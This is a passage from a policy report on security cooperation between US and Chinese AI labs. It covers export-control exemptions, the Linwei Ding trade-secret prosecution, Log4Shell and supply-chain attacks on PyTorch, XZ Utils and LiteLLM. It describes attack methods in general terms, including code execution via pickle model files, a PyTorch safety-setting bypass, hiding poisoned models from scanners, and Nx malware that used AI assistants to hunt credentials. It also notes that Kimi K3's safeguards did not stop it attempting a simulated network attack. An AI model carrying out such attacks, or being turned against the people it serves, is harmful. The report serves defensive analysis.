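There are good reasons to exempt published information. Licensing is pointless once everyone has the information, and requiring a licence for speech resembles censorship. American courts have been suspicious of such requirements. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued the government for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence, and an appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The full court later withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but by then the government was loosening its rules.

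For security knowledge, though, the exemption favours the least careful way of sharing. A cautious laboratory would tell only a few named engineers and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement. Both precautions limit further distribution, so the information does not count as published. Track II meetings have the same problem. A speaker who shows unpublished slides to six Chinese experts behind closed doors may need a licence, even though presenting the same slides at a conference open to the public would not require one.

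American law therefore makes selective sharing, which Swire recommended for unrepaired flaws, the hardest option to use with a Chinese partner. The rules do have some logic, because private sharing can easily give a rival an advantage, whereas American defenders can also read what is published. Criminals can read it too, which gives anyone who publishes a strong reason to leave out anything dangerous.

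The 2017 exemptions suggest a better approach, because they permit private exchanges for a defined purpose with people in defined roles. BIS could write a similar exemption for warnings about criminals' attempts to steal model weights, and let it cover companies on the Entity List. It would need to limit the exemption to facts about the attack. An American engineer could then privately tell Zhipu which server the thieves were using, without applying for a licence or alerting the thieves.

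## The Linwei Ding prosecution and its effect on scientific exchange

Export controls apply when a company chooses to send something abroad, but when an employee takes information without permission, American prosecutors usually rely on trade-secret law. They used it against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied designs for the company's AI computing systems while he was starting a business in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade-secret theft and economic espionage, but the judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

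Critics say that such prosecutions frighten honest scientists away from lawful work with Chinese colleagues. If so, the prosecutions would deter both theft and exchanges that a laboratory might want to permit.

### How Google lost the files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that helped AI chips run efficiently. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

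The trade secrets in those files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not include model weights, so someone with the files could not have run Google's Gemini model, but might have learned how to build the kind of computer that trained it.

A few weeks after the first uploads, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai, and he later circulated a document there that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. He did not tell Google about either company.

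Google's security staff caught Ding uploading more files in December 2023, while he was in China. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. Its staff then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

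Google's systems had logged the evidence all along, but nobody had acted on it. An alarm for large transfers would probably not have helped. If the documents averaged five megabytes each, they totalled about six gigabytes, so Ding could have taken them all in one day without triggering the 10-gigabyte alarm in the earlier example.

Background checks might not have helped, since Ding had worked at Google for three years before he began copying files. Export law did not stop him, because the deemed-export rules no longer applied to him once he became a permanent resident in 2021. Google limited access to the secrets to staff whose work involved them, including Ding. He mainly worked on software for graphics chips, but he could also read about the design of Google's own chips. Narrower access would have reduced the loss, but it would also have made work harder for engineers who need to understand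 how the parts fit together.

### Theft and economic espionage

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, and both require a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) gives the maximum penalties.

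| | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | Knowingly taking, copying or receiving a secret without permission | The same |
| **Intended benefit** | Economic benefit to anyone except the owner | Benefit to a foreign government, or to a body or agent of one |
| **State of mind** | Intended that benefit, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner | Intended or knew that the theft would benefit the foreign government |
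| **Maximum per count** | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding with four counts of theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. Ding argued that he could not be guilty of espionage because no government had sponsored him. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the charge depends only on what the defendant knew or intended. But Chhabria also called the claim that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself "dubious", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

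The espionage charges failed because of timing. Prosecutors told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but most of their evidence linking Ding to the Chinese state came from late 2023, when he was quoting Chinese AI policy to investors and applying to a government talent programme in Shanghai. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he intended to help two state-controlled organisations. Chhabria said at a hearing in June 2026 that he could hardly infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from what Ding did that autumn.

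Prosecutors might have avoided the problem by treating Ding's later download of the files to his own computer, in December 2023, as a separate theft. Chhabria doubted that they had put that argument to the jury. He acquitted Ding of espionage on 20 August. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that there was "no indication at trial" that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

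On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too lenient, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. At the sentencing he described the theft as "systematic" and "brazen", though his August ruling had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted by Atkins (2026) in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Perhaps he meant that Ding copied the files more capably than he planned how to use them.

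Both sides are appealing. The State Department has imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three related firms, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). American officials say MiraclePlus financed Zhisuan in return for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denies investing in it, as The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports. The indictment describes a signed investment agreement, but that doesn't show whether MiraclePlus paid.

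Some other technology thieves have received longer sentences. Anthony Levandowski got 18 months for stealing self-driving car secrets from Google, according to the Justice Department's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, although he had pleaded guilty and his case had no link to China. President Trump later pardoned him. Chenguang Gong got 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. AI companies also sue former staff themselves. In 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued an engineer it accused of taking secrets before a planned move to OpenAI.

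### Keeping secrets in a public trial

A trade-secret trial could easily disclose the stolen secrets more widely, since the jury has to see the documents. American law therefore requires judges to issue whatever orders are needed to keep the secrets confidential. Lawyers and expert witnesses typically promise not to disclose them, and the court can seal exhibits so that the public hears only a general description. The owner can explain to the judge under seal why something should stay secret. If the judge orders disclosure anyway, prosecutors can appeal before the trial continues.

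These rules can't keep the evidence from the defendant, who has a right to answer it. Ding's jurors also had to study more than 100 Google documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

The indictment, public from the start, reveals some of Google's defences. Because the law protects only owners who take reasonable measures to keep their trade secrets, prosecutors describe those measures in some detail. According to the indictment, Google logs transfers to outside storage services, limits the network access of employees who travel to China, North Korea or Iran, and compares where an employee scans a badge with where the same employee logs in. The indictment also explains how Ding avoided immediate detection.

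Most of these measures still work against a thief who has read about them, and prosecutors left out the alarm thresholds. But the document also shows how people can undermine a good rule. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge in California to make him appear present. A scan in California combined with a login from China should have triggered Google's location alarm, but prosecutors did not state whether it did.

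The first indictment also disclosed a small commercial secret by listing designs for version 6 of Google's AI chip among the stolen files, two months before Google announced its sixth-generation chip. The 2025 indictment describes the secrets in seven general categories without version numbers. A laboratory that reported the theft of its security plans would face a more serious disclosure problem, because it would have to persuade a court that its defences were reasonable while they were still in use.

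### The China Initiative

Fear of prosecution among Chinese-born scientists began well before Ding's arrest. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to pursue trade-secret theft and economic espionage linked to China. It produced some strong cases. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun of trying to steal jet-engine technology from American companies, and prosecutors could easily show a link to the state because he was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security.

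The programme also pursued academics who had not declared Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms. In December 2021 the magazine MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases against 148 people. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted by then. Several of the academic cases collapsed:

- Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, faced fraud charges for allegedly hiding a Chinese university post from NASA. The first jury could not agree, and a judge then acquitted him on every charge, as LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) records.
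- Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with concealing Chinese ties in a grant application. They dropped the case in January 2022, a year after his arrest.
- A jury convicted Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, on four counts in 2022. The trial judge threw out three, and an appeals court reversed the last in 2024.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge of national security cases, said he had found no bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had created a harmful perception of bias.

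### Evidence of a chilling effect

The best-known evidence is *Caught in the Crossfire*, a survey published in 2023 by Yu Xie and four co-authors. It drew responses from 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent planned to avoid applying for more.

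The survey shows that fear was common among respondents, but frightened academics may have been more likely to respond. It had no comparison group of other scientists and no earlier survey as a baseline. Respondents also worried about anti-Asian violence, which had risen during the pandemic, so prosecutions explain only part of their fear.

Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues examined the publication records of more than 100,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had begun asking universities about undisclosed foreign ties. The study compared scientists who had previously worked with partners in China with those whose foreign partners were elsewhere. After 2018 the number of papers published by the first group fell by around 2 per cent relative to the second, and the fall was larger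 when papers were weighted by citations.

The comparison rules out many explanations that would affect both groups, such as a general cut in funding. It can't fully rule out the pandemic, because China kept its borders closed longer than most countries. It also measures the effect of the NIH investigations more directly than the effect of prosecutions. Roughly 100 scientists lost their jobs over the NIH inquiries, most without being criminally charged, and a biologist may fear a letter from their university more than a trial in another state.

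*Building a Wall Around Science*, a 2024 working paper by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did became 4 per cent less likely to stay afterwards. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 per cent. There was also a trade war in those years, and visa rules tightened for Chinese students in sensitive fields. The study attributes these declines to political tension in general.

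In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, and found 87 of them still there. This is evidence against a mass departure, but the count excludes people who never came, and high salaries may have kept researchers who were afraid. The research group MacroPolo found that the share of leading AI researchers working in China grew from 11 to 28 per cent between 2019 and 2022. Much of that increase could be due to the growth of China's AI industry rather than to prosecutions.

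All of this evidence predates Ding's conviction, so none of it can measure the effect of his case. The evidence makes it likely that American investigations have had a moderate chilling effect, but how much of that effect is due to criminal trials is unknown.

### Honest researchers and security work

Defenders of the Ding prosecution can reply that it has little in common with the cases against Hu and Chen. Ding copied his employer's secrets, hid two other jobs and had a colleague fake his attendance. A scientist who makes mistakes on a form has done none of this, and a conviction for theft may reassure honest researchers by showing them what conduct is criminal. This argument is convincing for the theft counts, which Chhabria upheld.

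The espionage counts are less reassuring. After the verdict, a senior FBI official said that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", but Judge Chhabria later found that the evidence could not support this claim. Chhabria had also said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360. A Chinese-born engineer could conclude that applying to a talent programme or praising Chinese policy to investors might later turn an ordinary dispute with an employer into a spying case.

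Security researchers have more reason to worry than most engineers, because their ordinary work is finding ways to break in. A security tester's notes, unlike a chip designer's, may list every unrepaired gap in a laboratory's defences, and copying them to a personal account would look like preparation for an attack even if the tester only wanted to work at home. The work can also be a trade secret. Peter Williams, an Australian, stole eight zero-day exploits from the American defence contractor that employed him, according to the State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026). The same document announced sanctions on a Russian broker that advertises such tools to customers including the Russian government.

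Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main American anti-hacking law, but that policy does not cover trade secrets. China requires software companies to report flaws in their products to the government, which could make an espionage charge easier to prove than it was against Ding. Suppose an engineer secretly gives an employer's unpublished flaw reports to a Chinese company whose product has the same flaws. Section 1831 covers people who merely know that a foreign government will benefit, so a prosecutor could argue that an engineer familiar with China's rules knew its government would learn of the flaws.

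The argument works only if the engineer took the reports without permission. A researcher who shares their own findings, or an employer's findings with its approval, has not stolen anything. Laboratories could therefore remove much of the legal risk by giving named staff written permission for a defined exchange, such as telling a Chinese laboratory which server a criminal gang is using. This would protect those staff from a charge of theft, but export law would still apply.

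## Log4Shell and the open-source software that rival laboratories share

American and Chinese engineers already protect each other's systems through open-source software, without any agreement between their governments. When a Chinese engineer reports a flaw, the fix also reaches users in the United States, just as a fix to Firefox reaches users in China. The best-known example is Log4Shell, a flaw that an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported in November 2021.

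### The report from Alibaba Cloud

Log4j is a free software component that records what a program does so that engineers can look for errors later. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other programs. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data elsewhere on a network. If a message contained an address written in a certain way, Log4j would fetch code from that address and run it. An attacker could take over a server just by getting it to record such a message, for example by typing it into a login form.

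Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud discovered Log4Shell, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. The *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reconstructs most of what followed.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November | Chen emails Apache a description of the flaw and proof-of-concept code |
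| 29 November | Volunteers start reviewing a repair on a public website |
| 1 December | First known use of attack code, probably someone testing Chen's example |
| 9 December | Chen warns Apache that people are discussing the flaw on WeChat, and attacks begin |
| 10 December | Apache releases the repair |
| 13 December | Alibaba informs China's industry ministry |
| 22 December | Chinese media report that the ministry has suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud |

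Apache repaired the flaw for everybody at once. It has no list of who uses Log4j, so it couldn't have warned American users first. Users then had to install the repair, and one US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts to exploit it every second. By July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, although it warned that many organisations didn't record or report such attacks.

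The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in sharing information about attackers, according to Chinese media reports cited by the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The reports said the ministry did so because the company had not told it about the flaw promptly. The newspaper later reported that Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how severe the flaw was. China's 48-hour reporting rule applied only if Alibaba's own products contained Log4j, in which case the company was 17 days late.

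The ministry probably suspended the partnership because of Alibaba's report, but it never explained the decision publicly, and the Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm the reason. In July 2022 a Chinese embassy official gave the board a statement from the ministry that described Alibaba's discovery and report as "worthy of recognition", but he would not answer questions. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, also applauded the person who reported the flaw, according to CBS News.

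### The parts that both sides' laboratories use

AI laboratories also build much of their software from open-source parts. An engineer who wants to run a published model typically goes through four steps:

1. The engineer writes a program that uses a code library such as PyTorch, which supplies ready-made functions for building and training neural networks. PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to the Linux Foundation.
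2. An installer downloads PyTorch from a package registry, usually the Python Package Index (PyPI). It also downloads PyTorch's dependencies, which are the other packages it needs in order to work, and then their dependencies.
3. The engineer downloads the model's weights from a model hub, such as Hugging Face or Alibaba's ModelScope.
4. Serving software such as vLLM loads the weights onto the chips and answers users' requests.

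A company that uses several models may add a gateway like LiteLLM, which forwards each request to the right model and therefore holds the access keys for all of them. If an attacker inserts malicious code into any of these parts, the code runs with the permissions of whoever installed that part, which in a laboratory may include access to the weights.

American and Chinese laboratories use the same open-source software because rewriting it would take a lot of work and gain them little. OpenAI made PyTorch its standard in 2020. DeepSeek wrote in 2025 that its training software relied on PyTorch and that it had built its serving software on vLLM. Published models also come in a few common formats, which Chinese security researchers study as closely as Western researchers do. One Chinese researcher, who uses the name bayuncao, compared the risks of these formats in slides hosted by Qihoo 360.

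Chinese engineers also write and repair the shared code. Huawei's staff contributed more individual changes to Linux 5.10, released in 2020, than any other company's. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, has helped Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other companies improve their products, according to the speaker notes for *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song's conference talk about a flaw in PyTorch.

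### Model files that run code

The flaw was in how PyTorch opens model files. Engineers have traditionally saved PyTorch models in pickle, a Python format that stores data along with instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can make Python call almost any function, so opening the file can run a program. bayuncao describes a model on Hugging Face that opened a connection to an attacker as soon as somebody loaded it.

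Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which holds only the numbers and a short description of how to arrange them, so the file contains no code for the computer to run. bayuncao rates the risk of safetensors running hostile code as zero, and that of PyTorch's own format as very high.

PyTorch's developers had also added a setting called `weights_only`, meant to make pickle files safe to load, but Zhou and Song showed that an attacker could get around it. According to Conference Intel's summary, *Unveiling the Hidden Perils of the TorchScript Engine in PyTorch* (2025), PyTorch processed one kind of model file separately, using built-in operations that could read and write files, and the attack worked against vLLM and a widely used Hugging Face library.

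*CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from the Spanish government's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and lists PyTorch 2.6.0 as the first safe version. That version came out in January 2025. The public advisory, which credits Zhou, appeared in April in OSV (2025), a database of open-source flaws. Users who updated promptly were therefore safe before the details were published. But some projects required an older version of PyTorch, and Conference Intel notes that their users stayed exposed long after the fix.

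Attackers can evade the scanners that search pickle files for dangerous instructions. The Hacker News reported that the security company JFrog found ways to make one scanner, Picklescan, pass malicious files as safe. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published methods for hiding poisoned models from detection. The paper can help a laboratory in California improve its scanner or help a thief get past it.

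### Poisoned packages

Attackers can also poison the packages that a laboratory installs. In December 2022 the test versions of PyTorch needed a package called `torchtriton`, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Somebody uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the public package index, and the installer downloaded that one instead. For five days, Linux users who installed the test version also got a program that could copy files from their home folders, including the keys they used to log in to other machines. Users downloaded the malicious package more than 2,000 times.

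The attack on XZ Utils, which compresses files on most Linux systems, took far longer to prepare. A single volunteer maintained the project. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful contributions for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to share control. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor that only the holder of a secret key could use. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. The compromised versions had reached only test and frequently updated editions of Linux by then, but they would probably have spread to a large share of the world's servers if he hadn't noticed.

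Such attacks have become more common, and they increasingly involve AI tools. The security company Kaspersky detected 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, 37 per cent more than in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. In August 2025 criminals added malicious code to Nx, a tool for building software, that used AI assistants on victims' computers to search for passwords and keys. The security company Wiz later counted 2,180 affected accounts on GitHub, the main site for open-source code.

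In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to attack one project after another. It began with Trivy, a program that scans software for flaws. Trivy's maker, Aqua, had replaced its passwords and keys after an earlier break-in, but not all at once, so the attackers may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones. On 19 March they altered 76 of the 77 published versions of a tool that runs Trivy automatically, according to Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise*. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* reports that five days later the group uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which had more than 95 million downloads a month.

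Callum McMahon of the forecasting service FutureSearch reported the malware after it disrupted his computer, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). PyPI no longer offers the two versions, but the attackers had already collected many keys. In August analysts linked a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service and Samsung. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) rightly treats this as possible exposure, because a company's name in the archive doesn't prove that anybody broke into its network.

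One confirmed victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Criminals offered about four terabytes of its files for sale, according to Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite*. The laboratories worried most that competitors could learn how they select and label their data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. Clubic also reports a warning that the material could reach Chinese laboratories, so a criminal attack on shared software may still help one rival more than the other.

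An attacker compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that the company had accidentally published in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) explains that staff noticed and removed the file containing the key but never cancelled the key. Users downloaded the poisoned version about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach.

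The poisoned version of LiteLLM stayed on PyPI for one hour and 44 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Users normally download LiteLLM about 23 million times a week, or about 237,000 times in that period. They downloaded the poisoned version only about a fifth as many times, probably because many projects ask for a fixed older version. Staying on older versions also left people exposed to the PyTorch flaw after it was repaired. A laboratory that updates at once gets repairs quickly but also installs poisoned releases before anyone has noticed them.

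### What signatures and inventories can do

Developers can sign packages, and since 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation has offered a tool for signing models too. A signature shows who produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't help if an attacker controls the system that produces the file. LiteLLM had started signing some of its releases after the March attack and had tied publication to an account on one office laptop, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. In October the attacker used three engineers' credentials to make the release system build from a look-alike repository called Berri-AI instead of the real BerriAI. The resulting packages were poisoned but still signed.

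LiteLLM's official source code for that version contained no malware. The script that activated the XZ backdoor was also missing from the public source code and appeared only in the release files. A laboratory could catch both kinds of tampering by building the package itself from the public source and comparing the result with the released package. Laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco can do this equally well, without revealing anything about themselves.

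A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists all the components of a program. A company should be able to use it to check within minutes whether it runs a flawed or poisoned version of one. But when the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that kept inventories, none reported using them to find Log4j. The inventories often lacked version numbers and described components inconsistently. A laboratory might share the standard inventory format with a rival, but its completed inventory would show an attacker which old components it still runs.

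### Why rivals repair the same code

The Log4Shell repair helped users in both China and the United States, although nobody planned it as cooperation between rivals. Alibaba could have repaired its own copy of Log4j in private, but its engineers would have had to redo the change in every later version, and programs bought from other companies would have stayed vulnerable. By reporting the flaw, Alibaba got Apache to repair it. Apache had no practical way to exclude American users, and once it published the repair, neither government could keep it for itself.

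Sharing the Log4Shell report was also safe for Alibaba because it described Apache's public code and revealed almost nothing about Alibaba's own servers. But a report on how Alibaba guards its model weights would expose only Alibaba.

The two sides are similarly exposed to common flaws and face some of the same thieves. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to a surge in poisoned packages. Removing such a package protects anyone who might have installed it, whichever government they live under.

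### How public repair can fail

Like a Microsoft patch, a public fix shows attackers where the flaw is before everyone has installed the fix. Apache's volunteers worked on the Log4j fix in public for 11 days before releasing it. On 9 December a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted a partly hidden picture of a working attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to assume that the company, or someone connected to it, had found the flaw by studying a test version of the fix, but could not verify this. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer, and models like Mythos make those copies easier to attack.

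A state might also keep a flaw to itself, as the NSA once did with a Windows flaw. Because anyone can edit open-source code, the state could secretly repair its most sensitive servers while leaving its rival's vulnerable. It would have trouble protecting its hospitals and banks this way, since a change on thousands of machines is unlikely to stay secret. Keeping flaws secret is therefore most attractive to a government willing to put its own companies at risk to gather intelligence. The Cyber Safety Review Board worried about China's 48-hour rule for this reason, but found no evidence that China knew about Log4Shell before the public did, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*.

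In the XZ Utils case, a hostile contributor using the name Jia Tan abused the project's trust, and nobody has publicly established who that was. The name and most of the time stamps suggested China. However, some changes carried an Eastern European time zone, and Jia Tan had worked through Chinese holidays. Many suspect a state was responsible, but the Chinese details may have been a disguise.

### Restrictions on contributors and platforms

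A ban on Chinese contributors would not have stopped Jia Tan, who could have chosen another name. It would not have stopped the second LiteLLM attack either, because that attack relied on real employees' accounts. But it would have excluded people like Zhou, who used his own name and reported a serious flaw to PyTorch. Having a second person review every change and checking releases against the source would protect projects better, because neither depends on knowing where a contributor lives.

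In October 2024 the Linux project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions. Chinese developers have mostly avoided such removals because the Entity List limits what Americans may send to companies such as Huawei but doesn't forbid projects from accepting their code. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) note in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* that the Biden administration also created exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese ones on standards.

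Broader bans could do more harm. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology from China and joint AI research with Chinese companies. If such a law were read strictly, American maintainers might hesitate to accept a Chinese engineer's fix to PyTorch.

China's own restrictions also make shared software harder to secure. Users in mainland China have had trouble reaching Hugging Face directly since 2023, so many rely on ModelScope or on mirrors, which are copies run by somebody else. Mirror users have to trust another operator, and a mirror may keep offering a poisoned file after the original site has removed it. The suspension of Alibaba Cloud could also discourage companies from reporting flaws to foreign projects first. Alibaba Cloud's engineers still reported the PyTorch flaw a few years later, although other companies may have become more cautious without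 saying so.

Public repair has continued despite these restrictions because both sides still use the same code. If Chinese laboratories moved to their own version of PyTorch, an American repair would protect them only after somebody noticed and adapted it. In the meantime, attackers could read the repair to find the flaw and try to exploit it on Chinese servers.

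## Chinese open-weight releases and unequal stakes in weight security

Chinese AI companies share software repairs, and several also publish the weights of their best models, so anyone can download, run and retrain them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models secret. An American laboratory therefore has more to lose from theft than a Chinese one, which makes a fair exchange of security knowledge hard to arrange. Joint work against criminals also achieves less if the criminals can download a model only months behind the best.

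### The releases and how far they trail

The trend accelerated after DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025. By late 2026 the main publishers also included Alibaba (Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), formerly Zhipu. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that these companies gave up revenue by publishing, but gained trust and users around the world.

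Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Broader tests have found that Chinese models lag behind American ones.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the best public American models. Its method, borrowed from school testing, gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e<sup>δ − θ</sup>), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted these scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks),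 giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On the published scale, a 400-point lead means about ten times the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model 800, so on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

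DeepSeek's own results put its model level with American models only two months older. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between these results and CAISI's. DeepSeek's model came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it solved an estimated 32 per cent of the hacking tasks, compared with 71 per cent for GPT-5.5. A rigged or careless test seems unlikely, even though CAISI belongs to a government that might like to see a wide gap. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores.

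The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same score. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This finding came from 70 tests of narrow skills, and the gap was somewhat longer in attacks that take many steps.

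These figures mostly compare publicly available models, which leaves out Mythos Preview, so the lag behind the best model inside an American laboratory is probably longer.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The strongest American models, with their safeguards switched off, did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the American models completed 28.5.

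But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result suggests more danger to small, badly protected companies than to a large bank.

### What a publisher of weights still guards

If someone steals the weights of Mythos, Anthropic loses control over who uses the model and may lose customers to whoever resells it. Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3 for free, so a spy doesn't need to break in to get them, and keeping them on an isolated network would protect nothing.

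Moonshot still has secrets. Its next model is as exclusive as an American one until it is published, and a competitor that stole it two months early could study it or sell access before Moonshot did. Laboratories also save intermediate copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, from which a thief might learn how the model acquired its skills. Some Chinese companies also keep finished models closed.

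Training methods may be worth more to a rival than the published weights. ChinaTalk notes that open-weight developers keep their training data, data preparation steps and training code private. Because such knowledge leaks easily through people, a Chinese developer may need compartmentalisation more than a cap on outgoing data.

The same companies run chat services and store what their users type. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and secret keys.

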